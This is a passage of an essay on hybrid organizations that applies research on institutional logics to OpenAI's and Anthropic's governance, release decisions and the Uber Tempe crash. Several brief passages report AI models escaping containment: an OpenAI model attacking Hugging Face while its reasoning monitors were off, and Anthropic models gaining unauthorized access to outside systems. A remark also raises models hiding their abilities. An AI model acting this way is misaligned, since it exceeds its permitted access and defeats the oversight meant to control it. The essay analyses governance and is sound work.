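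No authority has settled the purpose of frontier AI in this way, and the dispute over "any lawful use" was partly about who had the right to settle it. If two groups disagree about whether a system should exist, borrowing good practices from each will not satisfy them. The borrowed practices can also conflict. A lab might adopt a rigorous testing method from its researchers and a fixed launch calendar from its sales staff, without changing either, and find that the calendar leaves no time for the tests.

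### Separate units

Organizations can also give each logic its own department, so that specialists can apply their own standards without having to defend them every day. Government agencies divide security, privacy and civil rights in roughly this way. This separation makes coordination harder, and over time the departments can become rivals.

*Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) cites Mary Ann Glynn's study of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra. The musicians considered the orchestra an artistic organization, while the administrators considered it an economic one. The disagreement lasted for years and was hardest to manage during salary negotiations. One would expect separate units to fail here, because a salary settlement is a single decision that binds both groups. Deciding whether to release a model or approve it for an office is similar.

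Some organizations bring the groups together without merging them. In another study of French work-integration enterprises, Battilana and colleagues found that "spaces of negotiation" reduced conflict by giving employees responsible for different goals a place to work through their disagreements. *Functions of Dysfunction* (Ashforth and Reingen, 2014) describes a natural foods cooperative where power swung between idealists and pragmatists, and members used rituals to repair their relationships afterwards. The swings let both sides win sometimes, but the tension continued for at least a year after the 23 months of close observation.

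Taking turns at winning arguments works better in a shop than in a safety office. Idealists who lose an argument about which products to stock can try again next season, but an evaluator who loses one about releasing a model may not get another chance to prevent harm.

### Shared identity at two Bolivian banks

Leaders can also try to give everyone a common identity instead of separating the logics. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian banks, Banco Solidario and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes, that were among the first to make small loans on a commercial basis. Both combined a banking logic with a development logic, in which loans are meant to help poor borrowers.

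One bank recruited people who already held one logic or the other, including former bankers and social workers. They brought valuable experience but split into opposing groups, and the bank could not prevent conflict between them. The more successful approach was to hire people with little experience and train them to focus on doing the daily work of lending well. Battilana and Dorado conclude that a new kind of hybrid organization needs an identity that balances its logics, and that hiring and socialization are the crucial early ways to create one.

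The method takes time and gives up expertise. That may be acceptable in a loan office, where new employees can learn on the job, but a lab can hardly staff its biosecurity team with people who know nothing about biology. A strong shared identity might also weaken safety work, because employees whose whole idea of good work comes from their employer have no outside standard for noticing when the employer is wrong. Battilana and Dorado did not test this, and their comparison of two banks cannot rule out other reasons for the difference between them.

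### Guardrails at Digital Divide Data

A decade-long study of Digital Divide Data (DDD), a social enterprise, gives the fullest account of how an organization can stay hybrid. Jeremy Hockenstein and four friends founded DDD in 2001 to give disadvantaged Cambodians data-entry jobs, along with training and scholarships to help them move on to better-paid work. Its social and business missions were both central and seemed incompatible, the combination that should produce the most conflict.

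Smith and Besharov, who also devised the four types, conducted 34 interviews, attended board meetings and collected more than 3,000 documents from the founder's computer. One of them was a friend and colleague of Hockenstein's, which explains their access but is also a reason to read the account with some care.

At first, DDD put its social mission ahead of the business. It hired orphans, disabled people and women rescued from sex trafficking, regardless of their skills, and early applicants typed about eight words a minute. Managers stayed late to redo the new hires' work. In October 2004, a new board member with business experience reviewed the accounts and pointed out that DDD would run out of cash in less than three months.

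The leaders then shifted their focus toward the business. At a board meeting in March 2005, after a four-hour discussion of what their social mission meant, they agreed to build a sustainable company that would create opportunities for disadvantaged people. DDD later worked with a nonprofit that gave Cambodian school students aptitude tests and asked whether their families owned livestock and televisions to judge how poor they were. This let DDD hire people who were both poor and capable. By 2008 it covered its operating costs and employed nearly 500 people, but a review found little progress in spreading its model, and the board called for more social impact. DDD started planning an office in Kenya.

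Smith and Besharov attribute this stability to two features that reinforced each other. The first was "guardrails", which here means people, structures and outside relationships that protect a particular mission, not filters on an AI model. DDD had separate goals and financial statements for its two missions, a full-time director for the social one, and board members from both business and nonprofits. The second was that leaders saw the missions as contradictory but also dependent on each other. People who cared about only one mission left. The general manager in Phnom Penh, for example, had to resign after repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of the staff's development.

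With both features in place, leaders could experiment with cheap pilots until someone responsible for the neglected mission objected. The leaders then reconsidered what each mission required and tried something else. Over the ten years they noticed imbalances sooner, and the swings became smaller. In 2015, a new president who had not heard of the research asked the board, "What are my guardrails?" The leaders responded with a document setting out the social limits on how the business could grow.

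This arrangement requires two sets of goals and managers, and leaders willing to reopen the same argument for years. It would probably fail if the people protecting one mission lacked the authority to stop the others. Smith and Besharov also warn that when staff, structures and outside supporters are all divided between separate missions, each side may become less willing to compromise. They could not tell how much the arrangement depended on Hockenstein, who was still chief executive when they wrote.

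The 2004 crisis also shows that a guardrail can work even when it takes effect late. DDD had less than three months of cash left when the board member spoke up, which was enough time to change course and survive. A safety team that notices a danger might not have time to change course before the harm occurs.

### How individuals use logics

Employees also interpret the logics for themselves, so boards and departments do not settle every conflict. McPherson and Sauder's 2013 study of a drug court showed that staff borrowed one another's logics to win arguments. Similarly, an employee who worries that an AI tool treats applicants unfairly may talk about data leaks to persuade a security team to reject it. This can get a concern heard, but the record of the decision then won't reliably show what people were worried about, and the security team may fix the leak without addressing the unfairness.

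*Embedded in Hybrid Contexts* (Pache and Santos, 2013) models how individuals respond to two competing logics. People may ignore a logic, comply with it, resist it, combine it with the other one or keep the two separate. Their response depends on whether they are new to each logic, familiar with it or personally identified with it. A software engineer who has never met the idea of administrative fairness might overlook it, while a civil rights lawyer would be more likely to resist a tool that violated it.

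Some organizations deliberately leave room for personal judgment. In *'God at Work'*, Gümüsay, Smets and Morris describe this kind of "elastic hybridity" at an Islamic bank in Germany whose religious and commercial logics were both central and incompatible. This flexibility may be humane for employees, but it can make their decisions about other people inconsistent. If each caseworker decides how far to trust an AI summary, two applicants with the same facts may get different answers.

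### Mission drift

Mission drift is an organization's gradual shift toward one of its missions at the expense of another. It can happen without anyone choosing it or trying to deceive outsiders. DDD drifted toward its social mission before 2004 and toward its business mission by 2008, and corrected itself both times.

Researchers do not know how often hybrids drift toward one mission. Smith and Besharov chose DDD because its success was unusually revealing, and they do not suggest that such success is easy or common. They note that many hybrids in earlier research wavered between success and failure or drifted. But researchers tend to pick organizations with an interesting struggle, so the proportion of troubled cases in the literature is weak evidence about hybrids in general. Organizations that collapsed early are also harder to study than those that survived.

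Whether the French enterprises drifted from their social purpose depends on how strictly one defines drift. None of the people Pache and Santos interviewed could name an enterprise that had abandoned its social purpose for profit. One expert said the more realistic danger was hiring people who did not need the help, and added, "Everyone has done that occasionally." The employment agency's checks kept this practice from becoming systematic.

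Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, surveyed the governance of 70 social enterprises and found two types. Conforming hybrids give priority to a single logic, while dissenting hybrids use selective coupling, defiance and innovation. The survey doesn't show whether conforming hybrids drifted toward one logic or their founders designed them that way. Finding out would require observing the same enterprises over several years.

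For an AI lab, the equivalent evidence would be a series of decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted. A single release that favored revenue would not establish drift, because DDD also favored one mission for years at a time. A stronger sign would be that nobody responsible for safety could get the imbalance corrected.

### From small enterprises to AI

The main difficulty in applying this research to AI is the scale of the possible harm. DDD had 500 computer operators and about $2 million in revenue when the close study ended. If it had gone bankrupt, its employees would have suffered badly, but few other people would have noticed. A frontier model with a serious flaw can affect many organizations at once, as well as people who have never used it.

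The right response to conflicting logics depends on the scale of the possible harm. DDD learned by trying things that were easy to reverse, such as a temporary office in rented space. An agency can do the same by testing an AI tool in one office before adopting it everywhere. A lab has less room to experiment with a model that might help someone build a weapon, because one failure could be irreversible. The lab would also get less feedback, since a small risk of catastrophe may show no signs until the catastrophe happens, whereas a board can see in the accounts that money is running out.

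The people at risk at DDD were also better placed to complain than those in many AI projects. When DDD's operators read that they earned about 40 cents an hour, they formed a union and protested, and the leaders changed their personnel policies. The operators were both employees and the people DDD's mission was meant to help. Someone who loses benefits because of a bad AI summary may not know that the office used AI, and has no colleague on the board.

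These studies also mostly examine what happens inside one organization. DDD's leaders could call a meeting, change a budget or ask a manager to resign. In a deployment project, the lab, the agency and the auditor have no common board, and their main connection may be a contract. A shared identity would be hard to create among them, and creating one would undermine the auditor's independence.

Research on medical care comes closer to the stakes of AI. Carol Heimer's 1999 study of neonatal intensive care showed law, medicine and family competing over the treatment of newborns, where a mistake can be fatal. But each decision concerns one child, and staff can see how the child responds.

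Capo (2025), in *The U-shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance*, suggests that earlier findings on performance were mixed partly because most studies covered organizations with only two logics. An abstract of the same title describes a U-shaped pattern in data on 336 general hospitals in California, where performance fell as hospitals took on more logics, then rose as still more gave them new ways to combine practices. This is encouraging for AI projects, which usually involve more than two logics, but it is not evidence that adding logics makes a system safer, because a hospital can perform well as an organization and still harm some of its patients.

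## OpenAI and Anthropic as hybrid organizations

Digital Divide Data protected its social mission by keeping separate accounts and making a director responsible for the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have used corporate law to protect their safety missions from the investors who pay for their models. Most of these legal devices determine who picks the directors. Only one, a committee at OpenAI, gives anyone outside management direct power to stop a release.

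### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit arm

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation stated that it did not exist for anyone's private gain, so its directors had no shareholders to please. But OpenAI also could not raise money by selling shares when its research needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment.

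OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Directors with a financial stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap limited investors' returns from an enormous success but had no bearing on whether a particular model was ready. An investor who had made 20 times their money had the same reason to want a quick launch as a shareholder in any other company.

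In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter does not specify who could enforce this promise.

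AGI also acquired a commercial meaning. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) recounts that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no right to benefit from AGI under their agreement, and that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI could declare AGI only after generating $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward both companies for delay or for vagueness about what a model can do. No public evidence links the threshold to a release decision, but it defined a central term of OpenAI's mission by profit.

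### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, and Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors also applied heavy pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

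The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay, and OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers. Many employees also held equity they were about to have a chance to sell. Resource dependence explains the reversal well, because the board gave way to the people whose work and money OpenAI needed.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. Fortune describes safety concerns as reportedly part of the reason for the firing. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, and according to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The new board had an interest in settling the matter, but the old board had not publicly cited a dangerous model either. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that formal control has limits, but much weaker evidence that the profit motive overrode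 safety concerns.

Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose independent board could make decisions that hurt its owner, Unilever. Seven American states responded to one dispute by selling almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered". An investor may see a mission board's power to impose such costs as a defect, but a safety researcher would probably see little use in a board without that power.

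### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI later proposed a structure that would have sidelined the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected it, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. In October 2025 they agreed to let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. The restructuring removed the profit cap. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion.

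According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through special "Class N" shares, and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

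The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It could have blocked Astra even after OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board.

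These powers have several gaps. The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court, but employees and customers cannot, because they are not parties to it. The Foundation's board could also give up its Class N shares, although it would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

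The overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company may be the largest gap. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group whose authors include Whitmer, found in September that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves to remove the company's directors. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a condition, which California shares, that a second director serve only the Foundation within a year. Ten months into that year, OpenAI had not named one, but it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

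Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members all work part-time. The company may not be to blame, because the memorandum gives the Foundation the final decision on what support it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may have given a better explanation in court when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had safety researchers. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety".

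The same campaigners had judged the settlement more favorably a year earlier. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the settlement contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal.

### Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its directors work under a looser rule. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If directors delay a model, this rule protects them from angry investors, but it does not require them to delay one. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough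 holding can sue over the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make directors take the company's public purpose seriously. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, explains that the founders wanted a group of experts to gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The trust has five trustee seats, and trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It owns one "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

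Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. The filing supports this only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a model was dangerous would have to persuade the directors to instruct management, or help replace them with directors who would, and the model might be on sale by then.

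The trust's majority also gives it less control than four of seven board seats would suggest. One of its four seats was empty in October, which left it with three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force early that month. The new structure adds a check on one "designated" director among the trust's four. A board committee can refuse the trust's choice for this seat and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without this check.

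The trust's record of using its powers is mixed. A commentator in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained in 2024 that the trust had not replaced two departed trustees or filled a vacant board seat. But in April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

### The public offering and the founders' vote

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. The buyers included Google and Broadcom, which are also Anthropic's suppliers.

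Under the terms of the offering, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single "Class F" share. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

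Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that Anthropic wanted the extra votes to insulate its founders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The votes would protect a decision to rush a model as much as an expensive decision to delay one. Such arrangements are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The founders' extra votes are therefore weak evidence of whether a safety logic guides the company.

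Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price but leaves them very rich if the company does well.

The trust's share does not expire, but others can change the trust's power in several ways. The charter in force before the offering allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholder agreed. Anthropic's original design also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders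 disliked. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees' votes come from "Class E" shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the board took Altman back. The offering gave Anthropic's staff a more direct way to support their chief executive against the trustees, because they could use a vote.

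The trust would become more powerful if enough founders left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could probably recognize a badly run company but might need help judging whether a model was hiding its abilities.

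### Have these devices changed a release?

| Device | What it can force | What it cannot force | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, before 2025 | The dismissal of the chief executive | Staff and investors to accept it | None known |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | A limit on investors' returns | Caution about a particular model | None known |
| OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares | The choice of company directors | Independent judgment from people on both boards | None known |
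| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Precautions, including a halt to a release | Action on dangers it never hears about | At least two delays |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Consideration of the public purpose | Priority for safety over profit | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of most directors, with a check on one | A halt to a release | None known |
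| Anthropic's founders' share | The result of most stockholder votes | The trust's choice of directors, unless employees help | None known |

The evidence for the two delays is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up models "many other times". According to Not For Private Gain, he also said nobody had pushed back.

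This sworn testimony partly rebuts the claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. But Not For Private Gain could not find out when the delays happened or why. The committee received its authority in September 2024, so the delays may predate the recapitalization. In that case, the attorneys general preserved a practice that already worked. It also matters whether the committee held back a dangerous model for months or waited a few days for a missing report.

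The power to halt a release could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures to contain them.

Anthropic has let safety shape its releases. It offers Mythos only to approved organizations, which presumably reduces its sales. There is no public evidence that the trust or its directors required this restriction, and management may have decided on it alone. A trust that elects like-minded directors could influence releases without ever having to object, so the lack of a visible intervention does not prove that the trust is powerless. It does not prove that the trust works, either.

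In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That would be a better test than any release so far, because it would show what happens when a delay is very expensive.

### How central and how compatible?

In Besharov and Smith's typology, OpenAI could be either a "contested" or an "estranged" hybrid, depending on the evidence used. Its charter makes the mission central and gives it top priority in safety decisions, and the slowdown before Astra's release showed that safety and commercial speed can require different actions. On that evidence, OpenAI is contested. But the Foundation's lack of oversight staff and Taylor's description of its role suggest that the mission is less central in practice, which would make OpenAI estranged. The committee's delays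 are evidence against the estranged label, but it is hard to know how strong that evidence is without details of the delays.

The safety mission is more clearly central to Anthropic, which risked billions of dollars to keep two limits on military use. It is less clear how compatible that mission is with the company's commercial goals. Most customers want a model that behaves predictably, so in everyday work Anthropic looks like an "aligned" hybrid.

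Anthropic is probably an aligned hybrid when safety means refusing to help someone make a weapon, but a contested one when safety would require slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. He writes that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow development only together with the rest of the industry. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Refusing the weapon request costs the company almost nothing, while leaving that equipment idle for six months could cost it an enormous amount.

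### Does commercial success serve safety?

Defenders of both companies can make a good case that commercial work supports safety. A lab that builds the most capable models can study their dangers before anyone else. Commercial success also brings influence. The Department of War negotiated with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons because it wanted Claude, and a research institute without a product would not have been able to negotiate terms.

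Successful labs can also set standards. Other labs followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, and California now penalizes developers that break their own published frameworks. Revenue pays for safety work, such as monitoring Astra. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is now worth nearly $200 billion, and Anthropic has put about 5 percent of the company into a fund for public benefit. If the careful labs fell behind, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

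Critics can reply that the most demanding promises have weakened as the companies have grown. Anthropic has dropped its 2023 promise to pause even if other developers do not. The document OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law exposes it to legal penalties but is less demanding than its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found that the document omits the framework's duty to stop developing a Critical model and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

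The critics also point to departures. The directors most concerned with safety lost their seats after the 2023 crisis, and prominent safety researchers later left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly in 2024 that safety had come second to products at OpenAI. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the dismissals in October 2026 removed three more researchers. Departures are ambiguous evidence, because people also leave for money or a better job. They can also benefit another lab, as Leike's move to Anthropic did.

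Both arguments are partly right, because commercial success pays for safety research but also gives a company more to lose by acting on the findings. The argument that commercial success displaces safety is stronger for promises to stop than for everyday safeguards, which have improved in some respects. Nobody can observe what would have happened if either company had stayed small, so it remains uncertain whether the world is safer with them at the frontier.

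### Are the safety missions hijacked?

Sarkar and Faik's three tests can show whether OpenAI and Anthropic use the language of safety while basing their decisions on commercial considerations. To treat both companies fairly, this section uses only their actions and legal obligations as evidence, not their statements of purpose.

Both companies meet the durability criterion, though with weaker protections than they once had. OpenAI kept a nonprofit in formal control when it created its for-profit arm in 2019 and when it recapitalized in 2025, but the profit cap lasted only six years. Anthropic's trust, created in 2023, remained in place after the public offering, but the founders gained a way to overrule it.

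OpenAI and Anthropic have both integrated safety into some core decisions. OpenAI slowed its training before releasing Astra, and its committee has delayed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos and rejected the military's terms. Their internal testing is less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic accidentally tested models without proper isolation, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

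Neither company fully passes the test of conflict resolution. OpenAI has the clearer rule, because its directors must ignore shareholders when they decide a safety issue. But nearly the same people sit on both of its boards, and the company has not said which decisions count as safety issues. Anthropic has an elaborate procedure for choosing directors, but they must balance safety against profit without a public rule for doing so.

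On this evidence, neither mission has simply been hijacked, because both companies have made real sacrifices for safety. The evidence doesn't show whether either company would put safety ahead of a launch it badly needed. OpenAI could make that question easier to answer by giving the dates and reasons for the committee's two delays in the annual public report that the 2025 agreement requires. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement, along with any advice the trustees gave before a release and what management did with it.

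## How safety concerns are lost between reviews

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but only over a danger that someone tells it about. In a deployment project, information about a danger may also have to pass between organizations. Each organization can review its own part competently and still leave the danger for another to address. The best evidence of how this happens comes from transport, where investigators can obtain records and interview staff after fatal accidents.

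### Safety as a property of a system in use

Most harm from a model depends on what people do with it, which a lab can't learn by testing the model alone. Suppose two benefits offices use the same AI tool to summarize applications. Caseworkers in one office read the whole file and use the summary as a reminder, while those in the other read only the summary. If the tool leaves out an applicant's disability, the first office will probably catch the mistake, but the second may refuse the applicant the money they live on.

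In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece about the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on the history of safety engineering to argue that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm comes from how software interacts with people, other systems and its surroundings. He calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron" and concludes that certifying models cannot settle whether they are safe. He also describes a "curse of flexibility", in which software that can do almost anything becomes so complex that nobody knows what it should and should not do, so nobody can sign off on its quality. Companies that build products on such a model have an even harder time because they cannot look inside it.

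A model's abilities limit what can go wrong, so Dobbe goes too far when he writes that the real safety risks of complex models had nothing to do with their capabilities. Much weaker models could not have attacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's did in 2026, and a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting. Labs are therefore right to test for such abilities before release. For many other harms, though, the setting matters at least as much as the model, so approval of the model is only part of the evidence an agency needs.

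### Five ways to lose a concern

If safety depends on the whole system in use, and each organization reviews only part of it, a concern can be lost in at least five ways. The examples in the table come from the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, and the two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliner within five months in 2018 and 2019.

| What goes wrong | Steps | Documented example |
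|---|---|---|
| The concern lies outside every scope | Each reviewer covers the risks in its own remit. Each finishes its work. Nobody compares the lists. | Federal rules covered the Tempe car's standard equipment and state rules covered its driver, but no rule covered the system doing the driving |
| Someone accepts evidence from a different setting | Reviewers assess a system. The system or its use changes. The old result stays on file. | Boeing gave a flight control program more power without reassessing it |
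| An approval rests on a condition nobody checks | One party approves the system on the assumption that somebody else will do something. Nobody makes sure of it. The approval stands. | Uber relied on attentive operators but rarely watched the videos that showed whether they were attentive |
| The person who sees the problem lacks an accepted language or channel | Someone notices a problem. It fits no category that leads to action, or no rule says whom to tell. The concern goes no further. | A Boeing engineer acting for the regulator raised a concern inside Boeing, but the regulator did not hear about it |
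| Each party treats another's approval as proof | One party approves a part. A second takes this as approval of the whole. A third relies on the second. | The regulator relied on Boeing, and Boeing's chief project engineer relied on the engineers below |

Safety concerns can be lost in these ways even when nobody lies or works carelessly, although investigators found plenty of carelessness and concealment in the two cases.

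### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, known as an operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

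The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

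Uber's engineers had designed the car to hold off braking for one second at that point because they worried that false alarms could make it swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

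Delaying braking made some sense if the operator was watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made two other decisions that depended on the operator's attention. During tests, it switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations later suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped sending a second employee in each car. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, so the company had one person both record them and watch the road, which let it run more cars.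 Both decisions had a practical reason, but together with the delayed braking they left one person's attention as the last safeguard.

A camera in each Uber car filmed the operator, so supervisors could easily check whether operators were paying attention. They rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the videos showed 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones, so managers had evidence of the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award.

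The NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation as well as a breach of the rules. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring shows that people are poor at supervising automated systems and miss more failures when failures are rare. Supervision can therefore get worse as a system improves. If an AI tool summarizes 99 applications out of 100 correctly, a caseworker will soon see little point in opening the full file, and may miss the error in the hundredth. When the federal personnel office argues that an official's independent review justifies a decision, it assumes the same kind of attention that Uber did.

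Some people at Uber knew about the hazard that the software did not account for. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber's trainers used motorized dummies to prepare them for it. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the division, with more than 1,000 employees, had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road tests. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, assessed those risks alongside other duties. Engineers, trainers and operations managers could each make a defensible decision while nobody was responsible for asking what would happen if the operator looked away.

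Federal regulators did not require an assessment of the test car's safety either. In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. A test car that shares the driving with a person does not fit this division well. The agency had no safety standards for automated driving. Switching off the Volvo's automatic braking broke no federal rule, because none required cars to have it. The agency invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require them or evaluate those it received. By the time the NTSB reported, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

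Arizona required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but had no process for verifying it. Companies that kept a person in the car only had to meet the requirements for ordinary drivers. Uber always had an operator on board, so it never submitted anything. The state was in effect relying on the operator, as Uber's engineers were. The safety of the tests depended on whether the operator was watching the road, which is harder to confirm than whether someone is in the car.

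The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car again, left Volvo's braking switched on and installed a camera that alerts supervisors when an operator looks away. Some of these changes took engineering work, but the company could have restored the second employee or watched its own videos at any time.

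### The Boeing 737 MAX

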